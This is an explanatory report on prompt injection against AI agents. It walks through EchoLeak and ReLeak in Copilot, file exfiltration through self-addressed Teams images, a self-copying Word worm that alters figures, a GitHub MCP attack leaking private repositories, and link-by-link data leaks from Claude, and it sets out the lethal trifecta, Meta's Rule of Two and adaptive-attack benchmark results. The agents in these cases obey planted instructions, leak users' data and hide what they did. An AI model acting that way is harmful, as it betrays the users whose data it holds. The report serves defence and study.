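The researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and files, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Teams that had no such condition. The researchers put the attacker's address, with the stolen data, inside a Teams address. The browser allowed the request because Teams was a permitted domain, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker.

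### What the user would have seen

"Zero-click" comes from phone hacking and means that the attack works without the victim clicking on anything. In EchoLeak, the user didn't have to open the email or approve an action either, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The main report in the general press, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, which suggests that the theft would begin when the email arrived. According to Ravia, the email would have no effect until an ordinary question led Copilot to retrieve it.

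According to Reddy and Gujral's (2025) case study, *EchoLeak*, the user would then have received an answer with, at most, what looked like a broken link or image. Copilot's references might have revealed the email, so the researchers who wrote it asked its "recipient" not to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

### What Microsoft could repair

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that none of them had been affected. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the fix took five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw. Microsoft first tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5 (high).

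A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, which divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The classifier is probabilistic, while a rule that blocks images from unknown servers is deterministic if it has no gaps. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "an inherent risk" of current language models and designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed. It could close the routes that EchoLeak used to get data out, but it could not guarantee that Copilot would ignore malicious instructions in future emails.

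Reddy and Gujral, who compared defences, also favour blocking the ways data can leave. They expect a strict content security policy to stop this kind of zero-click leak, but don't expect the same of labels that mark outside text as untrusted. They worked from public documents and ran no experiments. Rehberger reaches the same view from his attacks on Copilot. Copilot has access to private data and untrusted content by default, which are two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so only the third, a way to send data out, can realistically be controlled.

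But there have been many ways to get data out of Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how, a year before EchoLeak, a phishing email could make Copilot hide inbox data in a link as invisible characters. The data leaked if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. After EchoLeak, Rehberger got data out by having Copilot display a web page that loaded a font from his server. He found that the content security policy varied between the programs and sites that host Copilot and was often too permissive to rely on. Microsoft finished fixing this in March 2026. In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another attack chain, which needed one click.

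Aim's research team, by then part of Cato Networks, found three more zero-click routes in Copilot, which Simonovich disclosed in *ReLeak* (2026) on 3 December. Microsoft had patched them between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one route again put the data in an image address and relayed it through a Microsoft service, this time Bing. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia had published eighteen months earlier.

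### Messages to oneself

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that can act on a user's mail, files and Teams messages with the user's permissions. In May 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed that the agent could also leak files through images. PromptArmor hid five lines in an 81-line "skill", a file of instructions that users often find online and add to an agent. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, the agent followed the skill. The hidden lines described a supposed service for making previews of the user's documents. To use it, the agent had to collect a download link for each document, put the links into image addresses, and send the images to the user in a Teams message.

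Anyone with one of these links could download the file without logging in. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images and so sent the links to the attacker.

Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asked permission before it sent an email or posted in Teams. In practice, it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. A message to oneself normally discloses nothing, but it can if it contains external images. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and the agent's activity log never showed the contents of the message. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, searched more thoroughly than the model Cowork chose automatically and leaked more documents.

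PromptArmor published the finding as a risk in the product's design so that customers would know what they were accepting. Administrators can block downloads of sensitive files, but then Word, Excel and other apps cannot open those files either. PromptArmor also reported a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox to Microsoft, which confirmed in August that it had dealt with the problem.

### Hidden text that copies itself

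The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found an attack on Copilot for Word that doesn't need to send anything to an attacker. He hid instructions in a Word document in small white type on a white background. Copilot could still read them because it received the text without its formatting. When a user drafted a report with this document as a source, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the instructions were disguised as a rule for tracking sources. If the new report was then used as a source, it could affect the next document in the same way, even if the original no longer existed.

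Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, said this was the first hidden text of the kind he had seen that was designed to copy itself. Researchers, including Greshake and colleagues in a 2023 mock-up, had already built self-copying prompts for email assistants. Måløy's version spreads only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot using an infected file as a source, although Copilot can pick up such a file by itself while searching the user's storage. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* points out that merely opening the document did nothing in his demonstration and that there is no public evidence of real attacks.

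Måløy reported the problem on 6 March 2026 and gave Microsoft 144 days before he published, rather than the usual 90. *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, in iTnews, describes the attempts to fix it. In April, a new version of the editing feature blocked his original wording, but another wording worked. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had a version of the attack that worked on the even newer GPT-5.6. The problem was still not fixed when he published on 28 July, and he withheld the exact text of the attack.

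This time Microsoft could not stop the attack by blocking a route for data to leave, because the damage was a wrong number in a document the user had asked for. Måløy argues that a model must read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the text has already influenced the judgement. A second model screening the text first would have the same problem. Word could catch this particular trick by warning users about white text before Copilot reads it, but the warning would miss the same instructions in ordinary type on page 60 of a long contract.

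### The name and the news

Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for attacks like EchoLeak, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He defended the term by comparing it to "stack overflow", a narrower name than "buffer overflow" that helped engineers develop a specific defence. Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term because he considered EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks on a dozen earlier products, with the same cause.

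Ravia's term describes something software might check, which is whether text from outside a company is steering the use of data from inside it. But the comparison he uses to explain it is in effect Hardy's confused deputy, a decades-old term. Aim also had a commercial interest in a new category, since the same post offers the company's own guardrails against scope violations. The term still caught on, and United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* described it to general readers as "a new class of security flaw".

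The official description was of little use to those readers. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cyber security institute, describes the flaw in one sentence as an "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network, and doesn't mention email.

Goldman's article in *Fortune* was much more informative. She reported that the victim needn't click on anything, that Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and that the company said no customers had suffered. Gruss explained the cause well by asking readers to imagine "a person that does everything he reads". But the article didn't mention links, images or permitted domains, so readers couldn't tell how Microsoft had fixed Copilot while the "basic design flaw" remained. The headline quoted Gruss, whose company sells protection for AI systems, saying "I would be terrified".

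BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* gave readers poor advice when it told them to watch for content with instructions that made little sense to them, and to delete it. The EchoLeak email looked like a staff guide, and Ravia knew of nothing a user or administrator could have done to prevent the attack. Eighteen months later, the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) described ReLeak as a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The hackers were Cato's researchers, and Microsoft had already patched all three routes.

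One of the clearest explanations came in a short help desk notice about the Word attack, ACORD's *Copilot Can See Invisible Ink*. It told staff that "documents can carry text that's invisible to you but perfectly readable to Copilot", and asked them to know where a document came from before giving it to Copilot and to read the result before sharing it. Someone who follows that advice has a fair chance of noticing that a report's figures have halved. Reading the result might not reveal an EchoLeak attack, because Copilot's answer could be entirely correct even as data was being taken.

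## Simon Willison's three-part warning to users of agents

On 16 June 2025, five days after Aim published EchoLeak, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave readers a way to check their own agents without studying any particular attack. An agent can leak its user's data, he wrote, if it combines three capabilities:

- It has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, by any route that lets an attacker's text or images reach the model.
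- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data off.

Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. An agent that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions, and one that can't send anything out may follow those instructions but can't pass the data to the attacker. This is true however well or badly the model resists injection.

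Willison addressed users as well as developers because many users now assemble their own agents. His post lists fourteen products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, that had been open to this kind of theft. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They could do this because each controlled a whole product. A user who connects tools through MCP may take a mailbox tool from one company, a browser from another and a customer database from a third, and none of these companies can tell when its tool completes the dangerous combination. Willison had recently written about two papers on designing safer agents, but their advice was for people who write the software and didn't help people who combine finished tools.

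In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025), Willison complained that MCP outsources critical security decisions to users, which he didn't think was reasonable. He still left those decisions to users in his own warning, because he knew of nothing else that would protect someone who mixes tools.

### Three permissions in one GitHub tool

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by filing an "issue", and anyone can read its "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. GitHub's official MCP server is a program that gives a language model tools for working with repositories, issues and pull requests.

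In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could use these tools against their user. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers filed an issue on the game, in which they wrote that the game's author deserved more recognition. They asked for a section about the author, based on the introductory files in all of the author's repositories, and added that the author didn't care about privacy.

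The user then asked Claude Opus 4, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the game that publicly revealed the user's private projects, salary and plans to move to South America. In its closing message, which Willison showed in his talk, the agent reported that it had dealt with the request for author recognition.

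The GitHub MCP server had no bug. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that it works on the user's account. It therefore gave the agent the user's access to private repositories. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching the server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that he had been warning about this kind of attack. He had expected it to come from several servers combined, but this one supplied all three conditions by itself.

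| Condition | Permission that supplies it | How to remove it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Reading every repository in the account | Use an access token for the public repository only | Help that draws on the private projects |
| Untrusted content | Reading issues that anyone can file | Show the agent only issues from known colleagues | Help with bug reports from the public |
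| A way out | Opening pull requests that anyone can read | Make access read-only, or approve each change | Changes made while the user does something else |

For this user, access to private data would have been the easiest of the three to give up, because the request concerned only the game. In the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the programmer losvedir pointed out that GitHub already issues tokens for a single repository. Invariant Labs found fixed tokens too rigid and proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its commercial product can enforce. The user could still work on every project under that rule, in separate sessions.

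Approving each change depends on the user's attention. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm every tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

In August, GitHub's server began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking any that contain an exposed secret, such as an access token (GitHub, 2025). GitHub says this won't stop leaks of other data. The scanner wouldn't flag a salary or a plan to emigrate, so the Pac-Man attack would probably still work.

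A condition that the user has removed can also return. If the user makes the GitHub server read-only and later adds a browser, the agent can again send data out, for example by putting it in a web address, and nobody at GitHub would know.

### A name that people have to look up

Willison coins terms as a hobby, and in his August talk he said "prompt injection" had taught him that people guess what a new term means instead of looking it up. If a meaning seems obvious, they adopt it. He therefore chose "lethal trifecta," a phrase whose meaning nobody could guess. Someone who hears it knows that three things are dangerous together but has to search for what they are, and Willison hoped the search would lead to his post.

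Willison used the phrase "the ability to externally communicate" in the post because he doubted that many readers knew the word "exfiltration".

Willison had already used the phrase "lethal trifecta" in his May note on the GitHub case, and by August 2026 his weblog had thirty posts under that label, listed in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. In many of them, he runs through the same checklist for a new product. In July 2025, for example, he applied it to the MCP server of Supabase, a database service. A developer asks an agent to list the latest support tickets, and one ticket, written by an attacker, contains an instruction to copy the contents of a private table into the ticket. The database holds the private data, the ticket is the untrusted content, and the attacker can read the reply. Supabase recommended a read-only setting in its documentation, which prevents the agent from leaking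 the data this way because it can no longer write to the ticket. Willison thought the documentation should also explain much more plainly why the setting mattered.

The phrase spread quickly. *Agentic AI and Security*, a guide on Martin Fowler's website for programmers, used it to introduce the biggest risks of agents. In *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?*, Bowley found Willison's article "a bit technical" and restated it with office examples, using invoices and HR files for the private data, and customer emails and supplier documents for the untrusted content.

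But people who look up the term don't always find Willison's explanation. By October 2025, Krohn was telling podcast listeners, in *The “Lethal Trifecta”*, that The Economist had coined it. Envisioning's glossary entry *Lethal Trifecta* credits Willison but misdates the term to 2024 and replaces one of the three parts, the agent's ability to send data out, with memory that persists between sessions. A reader who followed this version might switch off an agent's memory and feel safe, but the GitHub attack needed only one session and no such memory. The name gives no hint of the three parts, which keeps readers from guessing them wrongly but also from noticing when a definition is wrong.

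Others disliked the word "lethal". On a forum where people discuss whether AI could kill everyone, one reader objected that stolen data is not lethal and found the usage disturbing. The person who shared Willison's post conceded that the word might be too strong, but said security specialists often use it loosely. That is fair, but Willison was writing for users who don't know the jargon. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on a security weblog, also preferred the name of a later rule from Meta, calling it "more down to earth".

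### The Economist and the failing grade

The Economist ran two articles on the trifecta within a week in September 2025. *Why AI systems might never be secure* explained the problem and reported Willison's fear that people would take it seriously only after an expensive theft. He told the magazine that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way. Meanwhile, companies were releasing tools with all three conditions built in. Willison (2025) was not a neutral judge of the article, since he had given an interview for it, but he called it the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication and hoped that decision-makers would read it.

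The passage Willison quoted with praise uses a weak real-world example. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers got it to swear at them. Those customers gave the chatbot its instructions themselves, and they stole nothing. A reader could conclude that prompt injection is something a company's customers do to its chatbot, the misunderstanding Willison had spent three years trying to correct.

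The other article was an opinion piece, republished as The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’*. It gave readers Willison's warning that ordinary users can create the trifecta by accident when they install the wrong combination of apps. It mainly argued that AI engineers should stop expecting to eliminate every fault and work with safety margins and error rates instead. It compared unpredictable language models to the iron used by Victorian builders, who couldn't trust its quality and so made bridges stronger than their calculations required. AI engineers might similarly use a more powerful model than the task needs, or limit how many queries a model takes from outside sources.

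In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) agreed with most of this as a description of building software on language models, but rejected it as security advice because, as he had said in his talk, "99% is a failing grade" in application security. In the June post he had said the same of 95%, the figure he found that sellers of protective filters typically advertised.

The argument rests on repetition. Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

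$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a better than 99% chance in 500. If it stops 95%, the chance exceeds 99% within 100 attempts. A weak iron beam may fail under a heavy load, but the load isn't directed by someone searching for weak beams. Willison drew a comparison with databases, saying that if the protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would have drained everyone's bank accounts long ago.

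Real attempts are not independent. A filter that recognises one wording will probably recognise close copies of it, which helps the defender. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. A company may also notice the first fifty attempts and block the sender. So nobody can use the formula to predict how long a particular agent will go before an attack succeeds, but it shows why a rate that would be excellent for most software can be poor for an agent that strangers can email as often as they like.

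Some error rates are acceptable in security. Mail providers rely on spam filters that miss some spam, because one unwanted message does little harm. A stolen file is more serious because its owner can't get it back. The Economist's article suggested not giving a model that needs some secrets "the keys to the kingdom". Willison gives similar advice. In November 2025 he told programmers to let coding agents see only passwords and keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that the victim of a theft loses little money. He accepts some risk of limited damage, but he objects to relying on a low probability of attack when the user could prevent the theft by removing one of the three conditions.

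### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that deletes a company's files on a stranger's instructions has leaked nothing, and Willison said in his talk that an agent whose tools can do damage has "a whole other set of problems". On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule that tries to include them. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, according to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

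- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't restart with an empty context window, the agent needs supervision, either by a person or through some other reliable check.

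Meta works through the choices for an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. Without A, it reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no sensitive data. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Limiting an agent to trusted senders or recipients is a weak way to remove a property, as earlier attacks show. The email worm that Greshake and colleagues built in 2023 sent itself to its victim's contacts, so it could arrive in a message from a close friend. PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork leaked files through a message sent only to the user, whom any list of trusted recipients would include. The test environment does remove B, but Email-Bot can't help users with their real mail there.

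An agent may also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access but permanently loses the ability to communicate. Hostile text from the web may still be in the context window and could distort the agent's answer, but it can no longer get the company's data out. Meta counts misinformation in an answer among the less serious consequences, which its rule doesn't cover.

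Meta credited both Willison and a rule that Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, adopted in 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had noted the rule's likeness to his trifecta two months before Meta published. *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Chrome's security team will generally refuse a new feature that has all three. In an unsafe language, such as C++, a small programming mistake can corrupt the computer's memory, and an attacker can exploit that by sending a web page that triggers the mistake.

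A browser programmer can often satisfy the rule by rewriting the risky part in a safer language, but an agent's developer cannot rewrite a language model to prevent hostile input from taking control of it. In Chromium's terms, the model therefore resembles code in an unsafe language, and the developer can allow it either untrustworthy inputs or high privilege, but not both. Read this way, Chromium's rule is stricter than Meta's and close to the limit on a model's privileges that David C recommended.

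Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, at first welcomed Meta's rule as a neat solution to the gap in his own. He then noticed a mistake in the diagram that came with it. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the diagram as three overlapping circles, with the overlap of any two labelled "Safe". That included A and C, the pair for an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things. Willison added a correction to his post, saying that such an agent can do harm even if it has no private data. It might read a hostile web page and then publish an insult from a company's public account. He also saw that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

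One of the rule's authors agreed that "safe" was wrong, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The author explained that B was meant to cover every system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B could then change things only where the changes do no serious harm, such as inside a tight sandbox. Under this broad definition, the rule covers Willison's example, because the company's public account would count as a sensitive system. But users now have to work out which of their systems count as sensitive, which is harder than checking whether an agent can read their files.

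### What an agent loses

Following either rule means giving up something the user probably wanted the agent for. Willison called access to private data one of the most common purposes of tools. A developer of GitHub's MCP server argued that the three dangerous capabilities are also the useful ones. A programmer working on private code may want an agent to search the public issues of someone else's software for a known bug, which already puts private code and strangers' text in the same context window. The developer thought some users could reasonably accept the risk if they checked each action as it happened. An email assistant that reads and answers mail meets all three conditions by design. In August 2025 Willison suspected that this was why nobody had yet released a successful one, despite enormous demand.

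His usual advice is to remove the agent's ability to send data out, because an agent that can read everything but send nothing can still do a lot of useful work. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests, takes the same approach. But it is hard to know whether every route for sending data out is closed. Anthropic had designed Claude's tool for fetching web pages so that Claude could not compose its own web addresses, which could have carried stolen data. In July 2026, Willison reported how Ayush Paul got around this. Claude was allowed to follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice asking AI assistants to find their user's profile by spelling out the user's name. Claude followed the links one letter at a time, and the site recorded the order. Paul obtained the user's name,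 home city and employer this way. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

When a task does need all three properties, Meta proposes human approval. The company admits that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval is poorly suited to some work, such as background processes. It hopes that other AI models will eventually supervise agents instead, which would bring back the error rates that Willison objects to. Meta also makes a more modest proposal to help people who assemble their own agents. Each MCP tool would declare which of the three properties it adds, and the software that connects the tools would ask for approval or refuse the action when a new tool would give the agent all three.

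## Twelve defences tested by attackers who adapt

When Willison criticises filters that stop 95% or 99% of attacks, he takes those percentages at face value. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether such figures hold for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the text to beat a particular defence. The fourteen researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

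### What the defences do and how they failed

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model focused on it. Ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the researchers' automated search raised the rate to about 95% or more. One successful text presented the attacker's action as a formality that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the user's request doesn't help against that. A third method, RPO, adds an automatically optimised passage to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and it failed 98% of the time.

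Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent does simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The search succeeded in 96% of cases. StruQ, which also targets prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed in every case.

Four of the twelve defences are classifiers that check the model's input or output. The search beat Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor at least 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful attack texts read like routine company rules, so a classifier that blocked them would also block a lot of legitimate text, as some of these filters already did. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against crude attacks.

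The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attackers got around it every time, in one case by redefining the model's existing task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. With that information, it found texts that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

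The researchers tested seven of the defences on AgentDojo with several models. These are the results for two of them:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ready-made attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, ready-made attacks | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
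| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

### How the attackers adapted

All the methods repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and revises them. In the automated search, one language model wrote new versions of the attack after reading how the agent had responded to earlier ones. Another model graded each version from 1 to 10, which showed which failed versions had come close to working. The search was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario but seldom needed that many. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching.

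For other defences, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model's weights change as it learns which attacks succeed. They also tried a method that uses the target model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. It beat RPO 96% of the time, but they consider such methods unreliable against language models in general.

Finally, they held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat all forty challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might work on a scenario that the search attempted once. Three participants tried all 29. The best solved 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

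### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

Let *s(x)* be the probability that a text *x* gets past a defence. A test with a fixed set of attacks *A* measures the average of *s* over that set. An attacker wants the best text in *X*, the set of everything they could write:

$$\text{fixed test} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} s(x) \qquad\qquad \text{attacker's aim} = \max_{x \in X} s(x)$$

A developer can bring the first number down to zero and leave the second near one. This can easily happen by accident, because the standard attacks are public and developers use them, or others like them, to build and train their defences. The result can be very misleading. GPT-5 Mini resisted all the ready-made attacks with no added defence, so any filter in the table would have scored a perfect 0% on it, even one that did nothing. The search still broke 75% of the scenarios on the undefended model.

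Guo and colleagues' retrained GPT-5-Mini showed the same gap. It scored perfectly on a fixed set of injections but failed 11.7% of the time against paid human attackers. Image-classifier researchers learned this lesson years earlier, after simple variants of known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image-classifier defences were a decade ago.

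In the automated search, a scenario counts as broken once any text succeeds, so a rate of 95% means that the search eventually found a working attack in 95% of scenarios, not that 95% of hostile emails would work. The researchers also gave the attacker ample computing power and, for the filters, the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who emails a company gets no such feedback, although they may be able to practise on their own account with the same product.

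### Single attempts and repeated ones

In June 2026, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr reported both kinds of rate in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They attacked three models on AgentDojo, using 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Their best method succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only 4.7% of the time on GPT-5. However, when they ran the whole search four times, at least one attack on GPT-5 worked in 30% of the combinations.

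The 4.7% average came from a reusable text that the attacker could wrap around any goal. A version tailored to each task averaged almost the same, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of the combinations, because its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks. The average therefore doesn't show how many of a user's tasks are at risk.

Texts optimised on the small open model almost never worked on GPT-5, so an attacker couldn't simply practise on a free model. Although better models are harder to attack, they also write more effective attacks. The success rate against GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7% when GPT-5 itself, rather than the smaller GPT-5-mini, wrote the reusable text.

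Hofer and colleagues cite a much larger test with human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on thirteen models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and also give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

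Even at 0.5%, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so people didn't run out of attacks. Skill was very unevenly spread. One participant wrote a whole family of nearly identical texts telling the agent that it was in a simulation, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When the organisers replayed a sample of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

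Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would have to guess or find out. But they could plant only one text per attempt and couldn't respond to the agent's reply. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. They treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for one-shot attacks of this kind.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has also organised a three-week bug bounty for injections against agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should show how far results from simulated tools carry over to real products.

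### The developers' own figures

AI companies publish a report on each major model's abilities and risks, called a "system card". VentureBeat singled out Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, because it broke down prompt injection results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

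Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that single attacks succeeded 0.43% of the time when the model operated a computer. In browser tests, attackers succeeded in one of 148 environments, compared with about 80% for Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 followed in July, and The Decoder reports that attacks on it failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Progress had not been steady, though, since Opus 4.8 without its safeguards had been easier to inject than Opus 4.7.

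OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack them. In August 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Malicious instructions in emails, web pages and other outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time. The figures were 3.32% and 2.94% for the smaller Terra and Luna versions. TechRepublic told its readers that these percentages are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its September model, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

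Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates for attacks, according to VentureBeat, but Dziemian and colleagues provide an outside measurement. When they replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Where the test stayed the same between models, attack success rates fell by a factor of between about three and more than a hundred. The largest falls come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said the result was a bit buried in the system card. The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers, but the numbers better support Schneier's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

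A low success rate can also reflect the attacks available at the time. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested a new adaptive method on seven models, with up to 129 runs of the agent for each combination of task and goal. On GPT-5.6 Luna, four earlier adaptive methods had broken at most 2.5% of the combinations, while the new one broke up to 14.8%. On Qwen-3.6-27B, an open model, the rate rose from 17.3% to 72.8%. Luna still resisted far better than the other six models, and the new method's average success rate across all seven was 61.4% in the main test.

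Developers of defences have begun to test against attackers who adapt. He and colleagues attacked their own PIPETTE-trained models with several adaptive methods, including a search much like the one Nasr and colleagues used, and reported attack success rates of 0% to 10% on AgentDojo. This is a far more demanding test than a list of old attacks, but it covers only the methods the researchers thought to try.

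### Six thousand emails and no leak

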